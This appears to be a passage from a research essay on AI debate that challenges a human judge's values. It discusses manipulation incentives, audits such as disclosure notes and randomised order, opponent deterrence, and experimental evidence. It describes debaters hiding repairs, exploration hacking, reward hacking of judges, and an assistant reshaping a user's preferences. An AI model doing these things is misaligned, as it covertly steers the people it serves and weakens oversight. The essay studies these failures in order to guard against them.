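A system has an *incentive* to change a person if doing so increases its reward in training. In the diagrams researchers use to show what affects what, a system has an incentive to control a feature of a person if a path runs from the system's actions through that feature to the reward. For the debater, the path runs from its argument to the commitment the councillor drops, then to her vote, and then to the debater's reward. Designers can sometimes remove such an incentive by training a system as if its output had no effect on certain parts of a person.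 Here, that would largely defeat the purpose of exposing inconsistencies, because a debater trained as if the councillor's commitments were fixed would have little incentive to tell her that they conflict.

The incentive is stronger when the system earns reward over a longer period. A recommender can gain by making its users' tastes more predictable, since predictable people are easier to keep engaged. Likewise, an assistant that earned reward from the councillor's approval over several years could gain by gradually giving her values that are easier to satisfy. It would then be changing the preferences it is supposed to serve. A debater that earns reward for a single verdict has less opportunity to do this, though it may have more if designers keep retraining it on the same judges.

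By *intent*, Carroll and colleagues mean that the system's behaviour looks like the product of reasoning or planning about how to reach some objective, not that the system has a human mind. An auditor could look for intent by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts, for example by making the debater defend the other side. If the debater attacks the promise when it supports the shelter, and attacks the duty to homeless people when it opposes the shelter, it is choosing its target to suit its side. Almost any competent advocate would do the same, so this alone is a poor reason to call the debater manipulative.

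*Covertness* matters because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded. They leave open, however, how much the person has to know. The councillor agreed to listen to two debaters who each wanted to win, but she may never have agreed to let a system pick out the commitment she would give up most easily.

Assessing *harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Without the debate, the councillor might have kept both commitments and voted without noticing that they conflict. If every change from that outcome counted as harm, learning anything would be harmful. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that separating good changes from bad ones requires a judgment about values. They also reject the more cautious option of calling all intentional influence manipulative, because it would include software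 that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn.

More recent research focuses on hidden objectives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. It cites Shen and colleagues, who found that AI agents with hidden incentives can change people's beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice. The DISARM researchers use the size of such changes to test an interface that warns users about manipulation. This measure is sensible when the agent's objective is secret, but it doesn't work as well for debate, because the councillor knows what the debater wants and a debater that clarified her thinking would also change her beliefs.

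### What developers and lawmakers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has human agency as one of its five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that promoting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The debater does this when it shows the councillor the conflict in her values, but it weakens her ability to choose when it leaves out a way to repair it.

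An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". A debater has an agenda by design, so building one from a general-purpose assistant means asking it to depart from that default. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its new examples, so the examples give little guidance in difficult cases. A truthful debater that omits a repair is one of those cases.

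Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but makes an exception where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Debate about values seems to be such a situation, because a debater that decides for itself how much to tell the judge gains by telling her less. This is a reason to give debaters a fixed rule, such as naming every way they know of to resolve the inconsistency in her values.

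The European Union's AI Act uses intent to define which manipulative techniques it prohibits. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which appeared while the law was still a draft, explains that the prohibition covers techniques a system uses "purposefully". It adopts the same undemanding notion of intent as Carroll and colleagues, which separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Under that notion, a debater that regularly omitted the losing repair would come closer to the prohibition than one that did so once by chance. The paper also warns against identifying manipulation too closely with covertness.

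### Would the argument survive disclosure?

An auditor doesn't have to choose among these definitions. Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined at all, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises this suspicion after reviewing the main attempts. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the particular feature of an influence that arouses suspicion and ask whether that feature is a problem. An auditor can test for several of these features.

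One is that the debater's choice of target may work only because the judge doesn't know about it. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as changing what people do through a chain of events that succeeds only because they are unaware of the chain. To check for this, the auditor could add a note at the end of the debate for half of the judges:

> This debater argued against your promise because its position requires you to break it. If it had defended the other side, it would have argued against your duty to homeless people.

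If fewer of these judges vote for the shelter, the debater's success depended partly on judges' ignorance. The auditor should write the note, because a debater's explanation of its own choice could also be an attempt to persuade.

This test misses influence that works even when the person is aware of it. Klenk describes an expert in online marketing who never planned to have children. As she approaches 30, she knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, but they still make her doubt her decision. A guilt trip may also work just as well after somebody points it out.

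Conversely, judges may distrust a good argument merely because its author benefits from it. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by attaching a similar note to an argument known to be good, such as that two identical résumés deserve the same decision. If the note reduces support for that argument by ten percentage points, a ten-point drop in the shelter debate is not evidence of manipulation.

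### Did the judge see every repair?

The most obvious fault in the councillor's debate is the missing repair, a way of resolving the conflict that was never presented. Checking that the transcript mentions every repair isn't enough, because a debater can mention one in half a sentence and dismiss it. A better check is to ask the judge, before she votes, to describe each repair in her own words and say what it would commit her to. If she can describe only one, she doesn't yet understand her options.

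No list of repairs is complete, because the councillor can amend a commitment in indefinitely many ways. She could break her promise for this shelter only, for any shelter in winter, or for any shelter at all. An auditor can reasonably insist that the list include the repairs that lead to different votes, and leave the finer distinctions to her. If the list is long, she may stop reading and pick whatever the last speaker recommended.

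Someone also has to decide which repair comes first and how to word it. Defenders of nudges say some influence of this kind is unavoidable, so nobody can object to choosing it deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man taking a crowded train to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the fact that some repair has to come first on the councillor's list doesn't entitle a debater to choose it. The auditor could randomise the order instead.

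### Would the judge have decided otherwise if the other side had spoken first?

Whoever speaks first can present one commitment as settled and the other as the problem. If the debater for the shelter opens, the councillor may treat her duty to homeless people as settled and the promise as the problem. If the debater against it opens, she may do the reverse. The order of speakers gives her no reason to prefer either commitment, so a verdict that depends on it suggests manipulation.

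The councillor can hear the debate for the first time only once, so the auditor has to compare groups of judges. Suppose that 60% of judges would vote for the shelter if its debater spoke first and 40% if its debater spoke second. The auditor would need about 100 judges in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. This is feasible for a question that many people can judge. For a dispute about one person's own promises, the auditor can use the same debaters on similar questions to learn how much speaking order generally affects their audiences, but this would be little evidence of how it affects the councillor herself.

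A difference between the groups doesn't necessarily mean that either debater manipulated the judges, because undecided judges may follow whatever they heard first. The test can also miss manipulation that works equally well from both positions. For example, a debater that always leaves out the repair that would make it lose will pass if the omission is as effective in the opening speech as in the reply.

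### Does the judge endorse the change later?

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. An auditor could ask the councillor a month after the vote whether she still thinks she was right to break her promise. This would catch some effects of pressure, since a person who acted against her judgment may regret it once the pressure has gone. It would also catch changes that fade, as those in Weddell's students did within weeks.

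Her later approval could itself be a product of the debate. If the debater persuaded her that promises to voters matter little, she will judge the broken promise by her new values and see nothing wrong with it. Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists raises the same difficulty. She has also defended her vote in public by then, so she has a motive to keep believing in it. Her disapproval would be ambiguous too. If the shelter has gone badly, she may regret the decision because of its results, even if nothing was wrong with how she reached it.

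Carroll and colleagues also mention asking people in advance what they would like to happen, as when a social network asks users how much time they want to spend on it next month. Before the debate, an auditor could ask the councillor, "What sort of argument should be able to persuade you to break a promise?" She might say that a risk to somebody's life should and that embarrassment shouldn't. If the debate then changes her mind with a sort of argument she approved beforehand, and she still approves a month later, her approval is much less likely to come from the debate alone. But this check lets her earlier judgment overrule her later one, even though she may have learned something in the debate that she couldn't have anticipated.

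Her answer a month later may also depend on what she knows about the debater. Gorin imagines a man who gives a friend sound advice for two months, solely so that the friend will trust him enough to believe an outrageous lie, but who has to leave the country before he can tell it. The advice has only helped the friend. If the friend then finds the plan in the man's journal, they may still reasonably conclude that he was manipulating them all along. An auditor who wants an informed answer should therefore tell the councillor how the debater chose its target before asking whether she approves.

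### Could the judge leave the conflict unresolved?

If the format requires the councillor to finish with consistent values and the debater shows her only one way to do so, she appears to have no choice. Carroll and colleagues report one definition of coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to one. The debater hasn't removed any of her options, but the effect is similar if she can see only one.

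She has to vote, and her vote decides what happens to the shelter, but it doesn't have to settle the conflict. She could vote for the shelter while still believing that she has wronged the residents, and without accepting any general rule about when promises give way. A verdict form can allow for this by asking about her decision and her principles separately, and by accepting "I have not resolved this" as an answer about the principles. The designer can then give the debater no reward for changing her principles, so that it has less reason to press her for more than the decision requires.

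Judges may not feel free to leave a conflict unresolved, even when the form gives them that option. A debater can discourage them from choosing it by remarking that serious people make up their minds. If hardly any judges choose it, an auditor should suspect that something is discouraging them, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often left conflicts alone when nobody argued with them. Frequent use is also hard to interpret, because judges may choose the option when they are tired or want to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

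### The case for one-sided argument

Someone could reply that this holds the debater to a standard that nobody applies to human advocates. A barrister doesn't tell the jury how it could reach either verdict, and campaigners for a homeless shelter don't draft their opponents' best proposal. A councillor who listens to an advocate knows there is more to say, because everyone understands what advocates do. By the standard of Carroll and colleagues, she is aware of the influence and has assented to it.

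Protecting judges from pressure also has a downside. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in influencing other people. The opposite vice is holding back when one ought to speak, as when somebody lets a drunk friend drive home. If the councillor made her promise carelessly to win votes, and people will die because she keeps it, she may later wish that someone had pressed her much harder. Persistent argument isn't necessarily manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to somebody who has made it clear that they are unwelcome. It calls this excessive but doesn't call it manipulative.

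The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to spare each other embarrassment. Most philosophers disagree, but few think it is always wrong on balance. For example, if a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision may well be doing the right thing, though it would have been better to find another way.

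That example depends on the woman having already made up her mind, so that the friend is helping her act on her own decision. The councillor has not yet decided between her promise and her duty to homeless people, so the debater can't claim to be helping her carry out a decision. The comparison with a barrister is stronger. It justifies the debater in choosing its side, putting its case as forcefully as the facts allow and telling the councillor that she is wrong.

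It gives less support to leaving out a repair. A barrister can omit the other side's best point because opposing counsel has the same evidence and a reason to raise it. The debater's opponent would also have good reason to mention the repair that keeps the promise, since it leads to a vote against the shelter. But this protects the councillor only if the opponent notices that repair. Neither debater has much reason to tell her that she could leave the conflict unresolved.

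## Whether an opposing debater protects the judge

The councillor's debater leaves out the repair that would let her keep her promise. AI debate has a built-in remedy, because a second debater earns its reward by pointing out what the first one omitted. The argument that this protects her has five steps:

1. The debater for the shelter shows that her promise conflicts with her duty to house people, and tells her to break the promise.
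2. The repair that keeps the promise leads to a vote against the shelter, so the opponent gains by telling her about it.
3. The first debater can expect that. If an exposed omission costs it the councillor's trust, it does better to mention the repair itself and argue against it.
4. The opponent faces the same pressure. With two equally skilful debaters, she therefore hears the case for and against every repair.
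5. She chooses the repair that best fits what she cares about.

Irving and Askell express a similar hope in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They expect misleading the judge to be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are reasonably well matched.

Step 3 works only if the opponent usually notices omissions and the judge penalises them. Suppose the debater for the shelter has a 50% chance of winning if it presents both repairs. If it hides one and nobody mentions it, its chance rises to 80%. If the opponent exposes the omission, its chance falls to 30%. When the opponent exposes omissions with probability *p*, a debater that hides the repair wins with probability

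0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*.

This is more than 50% whenever *p* is below 0.6, so an opponent that catches half of all omissions does not deter them. The councillor may instead think that omissions are normal for an advocate and not hold them against the debater. Exposure then only returns the debater's chance to 50%, so hiding the repair improves that chance unless the opponent catches every omission.

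### When the debaters are not evenly matched

The simplest way to match two debaters is to use copies of one model, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment with human judges. Copies have the same general ability, but may also share blind spots. If one copy doesn't think of a repair when arguing for the shelter, the other may not think of it when arguing against the shelter.

Two copies of a model may also be unequal on a particular question. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues had four AI models argue both sides of 145 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four models were more persuasive when defending the side they had favoured beforehand. If a model thinks that saving lives matters more than keeping promises, both copies presumably think so too, and the one that has to argue for keeping a promise starts at a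 disadvantage.

Another possible explanation is that the debaters and the judge simply shared many opinions, so a debater defending its own view was usually also defending the judge's. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. The quality ratings also fit this explanation. Another model, which compared arguments without knowing who had written them, rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. Debaters who argued against their own views apparently did not lose for lack of good arguments.

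A human opponent is unlikely to offset an AI debater's persuasive advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared leading AI systems with people who had proven persuasive skill or long professional experience, and who had strong incentives to succeed. The AI systems were more persuasive than these experts, including elite debaters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 5,267 people were tested on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments tested different AI systems against different comparisons. The newer one is the better guide to whether a human advocate could counter an AI debater in writing.

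Even a capable opponent needs to know what the judge is thinking to protect her. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between human experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The non-expert judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never realised there was an easy misunderstanding to correct. In their next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. In the councillor's case, the opponent might assume she knows she can keep her promise, and use its turns to discuss the shelter's cost.

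### When one repair is easier to defend

One of two equally skilful debaters can have more vivid material. The debater for the shelter can describe a man who slept in a doorway in January, while its opponent has to defend the trust that thousands of residents place in a councillor's word, which is hard to picture. Even if the judge would give the two considerations equal weight on reflection, the debater for the shelter may win most of the debates.

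UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses this kind of problem in its safety case sketch for debate. Random errors by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. As one remedy, it suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. This is hard to apply to values, because someone would first have to decide whether the man in the doorway distorts the councillor's judgment or reminds her what is at stake.

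UK AISI also worries that people know some truths only from seeing many examples, and can't defend them step by step. A councillor with twenty years in office may sense that broken promises do a town lasting damage without being able to explain how. The principle that lives come first takes one sentence to state, so a format that rewards explicit argument favours it. Her sense about promises may be wrong, but losing the argument is weak evidence of that.

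### Repairs that help neither debater

The health official's third repair, giving up "weight decides", left her choice between the two programmes open and so guaranteed neither debater a win.

If she has to choose A or B, however, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both gain by keeping quiet about the third repair. Any repair that changes the odds helps one of them. Suppose the debater for A has a 70% chance of winning, and mentioning the third repair would make the contest even. The debater for B should mention it, because its chance would rise from 30% to 50%.

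This protection has gaps, depending on how the designer sets up the game:

- *Verdicts that pay nobody.* Suppose the official may also answer "unresolved", and neither debater earns anything if she does. If the third repair would turn even odds into 35% for A, 35% for B and 30% for no verdict, both debaters lose by mentioning it.
- *Answers that nobody defends.* The repair might persuade her to split the budget between the programmes. If the debaters have committed themselves to A and B, neither has a reason to suggest it.
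- *Repairs that don't change the winner.* She might choose programme A under two different repairs but hold different principles afterwards. The debaters are indifferent between those repairs, although the difference matters to her and to any AI system that later relies on her recorded principles.

A debater might also fail to use a reply that would help it win. UK AISI calls one version of this problem *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. One of its examples is a model that doesn't use good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. UK AISI has ideas for detecting this but says it doesn't yet know how to rule it out.

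### Who speaks first, and whether the opponent really opposes

The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues compared simultaneous debates, where neither side saw the other's statement until the round was over, with sequential ones. In the sequential debates, the second debater saw the first one's statement before writing its own and had the last word. Each pairing of models produced 290 verdicts in the sequential format, and in five of the six pairings the second debater won significantly more often than chance. Human judges might react differently, but they could plausibly favor the second debater too, because nobody answers the final statement. When Carro and colleagues later tested human judges, they used only simultaneous statements.

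*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2026) also used moral questions, but without a separate judge. AI models discussed 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, continuing until they agreed on who was to blame or had completed four rounds. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, they agreed straight away on 66.1% of the disputes. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 agreed straight away in nearly 90% of disputes if Claude went first, while Claude agreed straight away in only about 40% if GPT-4.1 went first.

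The same model could rarely change its verdict in one format and readily change it in the other. In simultaneous discussions with Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes, while Claude changed its own in 28.2%. Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third in three-model discussions, over 70% of disputes ended with the verdict that the person asking was not at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

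An opponent that agrees with whoever spoke first will not tell the councillor about a missing repair. But Sachdeva and van Nuenen had told their models to find the correct verdict. The models gave way less often when told to concentrate on convincing the other side, and debaters rewarded only for winning should give way even less. The risk is greater when a designer asks general-purpose assistants to play the two sides without training them to compete.

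### Strong judges and weak judges

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments she could not have thought of and will correct a bias once somebody points it out, so debate improves her verdicts. A weak judge welcomes whatever supports her existing bias, so debaters learn to supply it and her verdicts get worse. This suggests that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. Irving and Askell call the idea "only intuition". The region between success and failure could be very wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them.

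Majority voting, one way of combining judges, shows how a threshold can arise when each judge has a 50% chance of being right. If 101 independent judges each have a 60% chance, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues partly tested amplification on factual questions. Besides recruiting people, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, then measured how often the AI judges identified the correct statement before and after a debate.

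| AI judge | Belief it was told to hold | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 a more accurate judge when it already leaned toward the right answer and a less accurate one when it leaned toward the wrong answer. Both versions of the judge had the same ability, so ability alone can't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 also became less accurate when it started from a false belief, while Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate. These results are limited evidence about people, because an AI system playing a part may stick to its instructions more rigidly than a person would stick to an opinion.

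The 507 human participants included judges who began with mistaken views, and those who read a debate became more accurate overall. The debaters did not know what any judge believed, so they could not adapt their arguments to a particular person. Confident verdicts were more often correct. Across the debates with human judges, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with three quarters of the 27.6% given with at least 85% confidence. Majority voting in small groups raised accuracy only to 62.5%, while giving more weight to confident members raised it to 65.3%.

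None of these measures carries over easily to values. On a factual question, a strong judge tends to find the truth. Irving and Askell want a judge who adjusts when a debater reveals her bias, but a judge who readily gives up a commitment when somebody attacks it is also easy to steer. Giving up the councillor's attachment to the promise is a sign of strength if that attachment is a bias, but may be a sign of weakness if the promise is something she cares about. Which of these it is depends on the question the debaters are arguing about. High confidence isn't a reliable sign of strength either, since a persuasive debater can produce it.

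A judge is stronger, whatever her values, if she can notice a premise she never accepted, spot a word whose meaning has changed, and ask whether there is another way to resolve the conflict. Researchers could test these abilities on cases with known answers, for instance by giving judges a conflict that can be resolved in three ways and debaters that mention only two.

### What an opponent can help the judge check

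*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when an opponent is useful. One AI model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the proposer, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic, scoring judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

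The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points under the main instructions in three of the five pairings of models, and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic, treating its disagreement as testimony. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether it applies where a computer can't verify the answer.

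It could apply to part of the councillor's debate. She can check whether she said both things, whether she holds the premises the debater added, and whether a proposed repair removes the conflict. An opponent that finds a mistake on any of these points gives her something to verify, much as a critic can show that a program fails on a particular input. But neither she nor the opponent can run that kind of check on the claim that keeping promises matters less than housing people. If she accepts the opponent's opinion on that claim, she is treating it as testimony.

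The experiment also suggests that the judge may not need a long debate. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique produced most of the benefit. If this also holds for conflicts between values, one critic that lists the missing repairs might protect her about as well as several rounds of argument, while giving the debaters fewer chances to manipulate her.

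### The judge's standard decides the winner

Even if both debaters are equally skilful and mention every way to repair the inconsistency, the result depends on the standard the judge applies. Giovannelli and Kent (2026) varied that standard in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*. Two AI debaters, an empiricist and a supernaturalist, argued about whether free will exists, and an AI adjudicator scored each exchange for logic and for ethics. The researchers varied how much each score counted and ran ten five-round debates for each setting.

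Suppose the empiricist scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, while the supernaturalist scores 0.3 for logic and 0.7 for ethics.

| Weight on logic / ethics | Empiricist | Supernaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The actual debates followed the same pattern. The empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator used logic alone or gave logic and ethics equal weight. When the adjudicator used only a duty-based ethical standard, the supernaturalist came out ahead, although its arguments were similar.

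When a question is about the judge's own wishes, judges with different values should reach different verdicts. For example, two councillors who care differently about promises ought to vote differently after the same debate. This doesn't apply to whether free will exists, because an argument's ethical merit has little bearing on whether its conclusion is true. Giovannelli and Kent also ran debates on whether AI should have rights and whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations, but only one on each question, as demonstrations.

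The researchers also fixed their adjudicator's standard in advance, and no debater could alter it. But the councillor judges by the same commitments that are under attack. If a debater persuades her early on that results matter more than promises, it changes how she weighs everything that follows, including the opponent's replies.

When a debate turns on values, nobody can say afterwards which debater was right. UK AISI avoids this problem by limiting its safety case to questions about AI research and excluding those that involve value judgments. Even with that limit, it expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

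### How far conversation with AI moves people's values

Human judges in the debate experiments assessed facts. Other researchers have tested whether AI systems can change people's moral views, but without an opposing debater. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on harming innocent people, and the other favored whatever produced the best overall result. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

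The researchers measured separately how strongly each person rejected causing harm and how strongly they favoured the best overall outcome. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rejecting harm and 0.98 on favouring the best outcome. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, which is still large for such brief conversations.

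Rokeach's view that values change only towards a person's existing self-image is hard to reconcile with this, unless people's self-images include both kinds of morality. But all three rounds used the same dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their answers from the conversation without adopting a new principle. A second study, with 274 people in the United States, offers some evidence against that explanation. Lyu and colleagues asked about 11 policies that the chatbots had not argued about, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on gun ownership. Their analysis linked the stronger rejection of harm to less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The chatbot that argued from results had no such effect on any of them.

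If these two chatbots debated each other, their effects might cancel out. But they might not, because the two kinds of argument differed in how long their effects lasted and in what else they changed. A councillor who heard both could therefore end up with different views from the ones she started with, even if the debaters were equally skilled.

Older adults also changed their moral judgments in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026). After reading an AI system's arguments against their answers to two trolley problems, 32% reversed their judgment about diverting the trolley and 37% about pushing a man in front of it. The experiment didn't test counterarguments from a person, so it can't show whether it mattered that an AI system wrote the arguments.

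Research on political opinions suggests that AI's persuasiveness depends heavily on the setting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot platform in everyday life. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This had little effect, largely because the subject seldom came up. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which was highly effective. A debate about the judge's values resembles that conversation much more than it resembles everyday use.

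People have some protection when they know that a system is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy positions, chosen because an earlier study had found AI persuasion effective on them. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on every position by an estimated two points or more. The councillor knows from the start that both debaters want her vote, so she may already have this protection. It makes her more cautious about what she hears, but it doesn't reveal what the debaters have left out.

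### The experiment that is missing

Each of these studies lacks at least one feature of the councillor's situation:

| Study | Questions | Who judged | Opposing AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Moral dilemmas and contested opinions | AI | Yes |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Blame in everyday disputes | The AI models themselves | Yes, but they sought agreement |
| Giovannelli and Kent | Mainly whether free will exists | AI | Yes |
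| Elasky and colleagues | Code and logic | AI | Yes, if the critic disagreed |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Science and technology | People and AI | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | People | No |

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which AI debaters attack a human judge's values. The persuasion studies were not designed to measure what happens when an AI system shows people that their commitments conflict.

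The closest evidence about hearing both sides comes from Kruse's work on gambles, where adding an argument for people's original choices did not make them switch less often. The added argument may still have helped them understand what they were choosing, but counting switches can't measure understanding.

An experiment on debate would have to measure that understanding. Researchers could find a real conflict in each participant's commitments, then randomly assign participants to hear one debater, hear two opposing debaters, or read a plain list of the repairs. If the opponent protects judges in the way the five steps describe, people who hear two debaters should be able to name more repairs than people who hear one, and their choices should depend less on which side has the more skilful debater. Comparing them with the group that reads the list would show whether the opponent adds anything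 beyond what the list provides.

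## Running and auditing a debate that challenges the judge's values

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for a debate that challenges its judge's values. Researchers have tested several of the parts, mostly on factual questions and gambles, and a designer who has to run such a debate now can combine them in this order:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the judge's commitments and her confidence in each | Tested on facts |
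| 2. Make the challenger state the whole inconsistent set | Tested on gambles, but with an experimenter stating it |
| 3. Let the judge correct the wording | Proposal |
| 4. Have both debaters list every repair and what it implies for the decision | Proposal |
| 5. Offer the choice neutrally, including leaving the conflict unresolved | Tested on gambles |
| 6. Ask her again later | Tested on investment choices, value rankings and moral dilemmas |

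### Before the debate starts

The health official first writes down her three commitments (equal weight, young first and weight decides) in her own words and rates her confidence in each from 0 to 100. Without this record, nobody could tell afterwards whether she gave up something she believed or something she had merely agreed to during the debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) recommends measuring judges' beliefs and biases. Carro and colleagues asked the judges in their 2026 experiment for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

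A judge's confidence can change even when the verdict doesn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates about COVID-19 with advice from a single AI system. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% after the advice and 9.9% after a debate. An auditor who recorded only verdicts would have missed both increases.

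Writing a commitment down may make the official defend it harder. A debater who saw her ratings would also know which commitment she would give up most easily, so the designer should show the debaters her commitments but not the ratings.

### Stating the conflict

The challenger then lists every commitment in the inconsistent set, along with any premise it has added, before it argues for a repair. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials OpenAI ran in 2019 that show why this matters. In these trials, an honest and a dishonest human debater argued about physics puzzles. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down wrongly and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked those claims tended to do badly, because the judge was already thinking in the dishonest debater's terms.

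Barnes and colleagues responded by having both debaters move simultaneously and each make a positive case. The official's debaters could likewise each write out the inconsistent set without seeing the other's version. She could then compare the two versions to see which premises are in dispute. Reading both takes time, and she may lose track of a long list, so a challenger that needs ten premises should have to defend the weakest ones first.

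The official should also be able to correct the wording. In the OpenAI trials, debaters had only 250 characters per argument, and the dishonest one could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater could question copies of its opponent that could not communicate with each other, then quote any inconsistent answers to the judge. Human teams could only approximate this, but a designer can easily copy an AI system as it was earlier in the debate. For example, the debater for programme A could ask such a copy of its opponent whether "younger deaths count for more" means "count the years left". If the copy says no and the opponent now says yes, the official knows that the claim has changed.

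The judge's corrections may go too far, so the auditor should keep both the original and the corrected versions. The auditor should also have her test any new exception on a case where she would like the result less, such as the hospital manager's.

### Listing the repairs and choosing one

Each debater now lists every repair it can think of and says which programme each repair would favour. The auditor merges the lists in random order and gives the result to the official, so she hears about the repairs, including giving up "weight decides", before anyone tells her which to prefer. A debater can still hide an unwelcome repair among trivial variations, so the auditor can group repairs that lead to the same decision and limit each entry to a sentence or two.

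Training experiments give some support for word limits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The paper adds that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently, so a designer shouldn't assume that a short debate about values is safe.

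For the choice itself, the designer can copy the screen that Nielsen and Rehbeck used for neutral confrontation. They told participants only that the rule would have chosen differently, used the same words for sensible and absurd rules, and made none of the possible repairs the default. In the online version, participants decided separately whether to keep the rule and whether to keep their choices. The official could similarly use a form to keep, amend or drop each commitment, and then choose a programme in a separate question. If she keeps all three commitments, she has left the conflict unresolved.

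Many judges will probably do that, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did, and tired judges may do it more often. The designer should therefore present the most important conflict first and raise only a few. An AI system that relies on the official's principles for later decisions may also learn less from her than its developers hoped.

### Asking again

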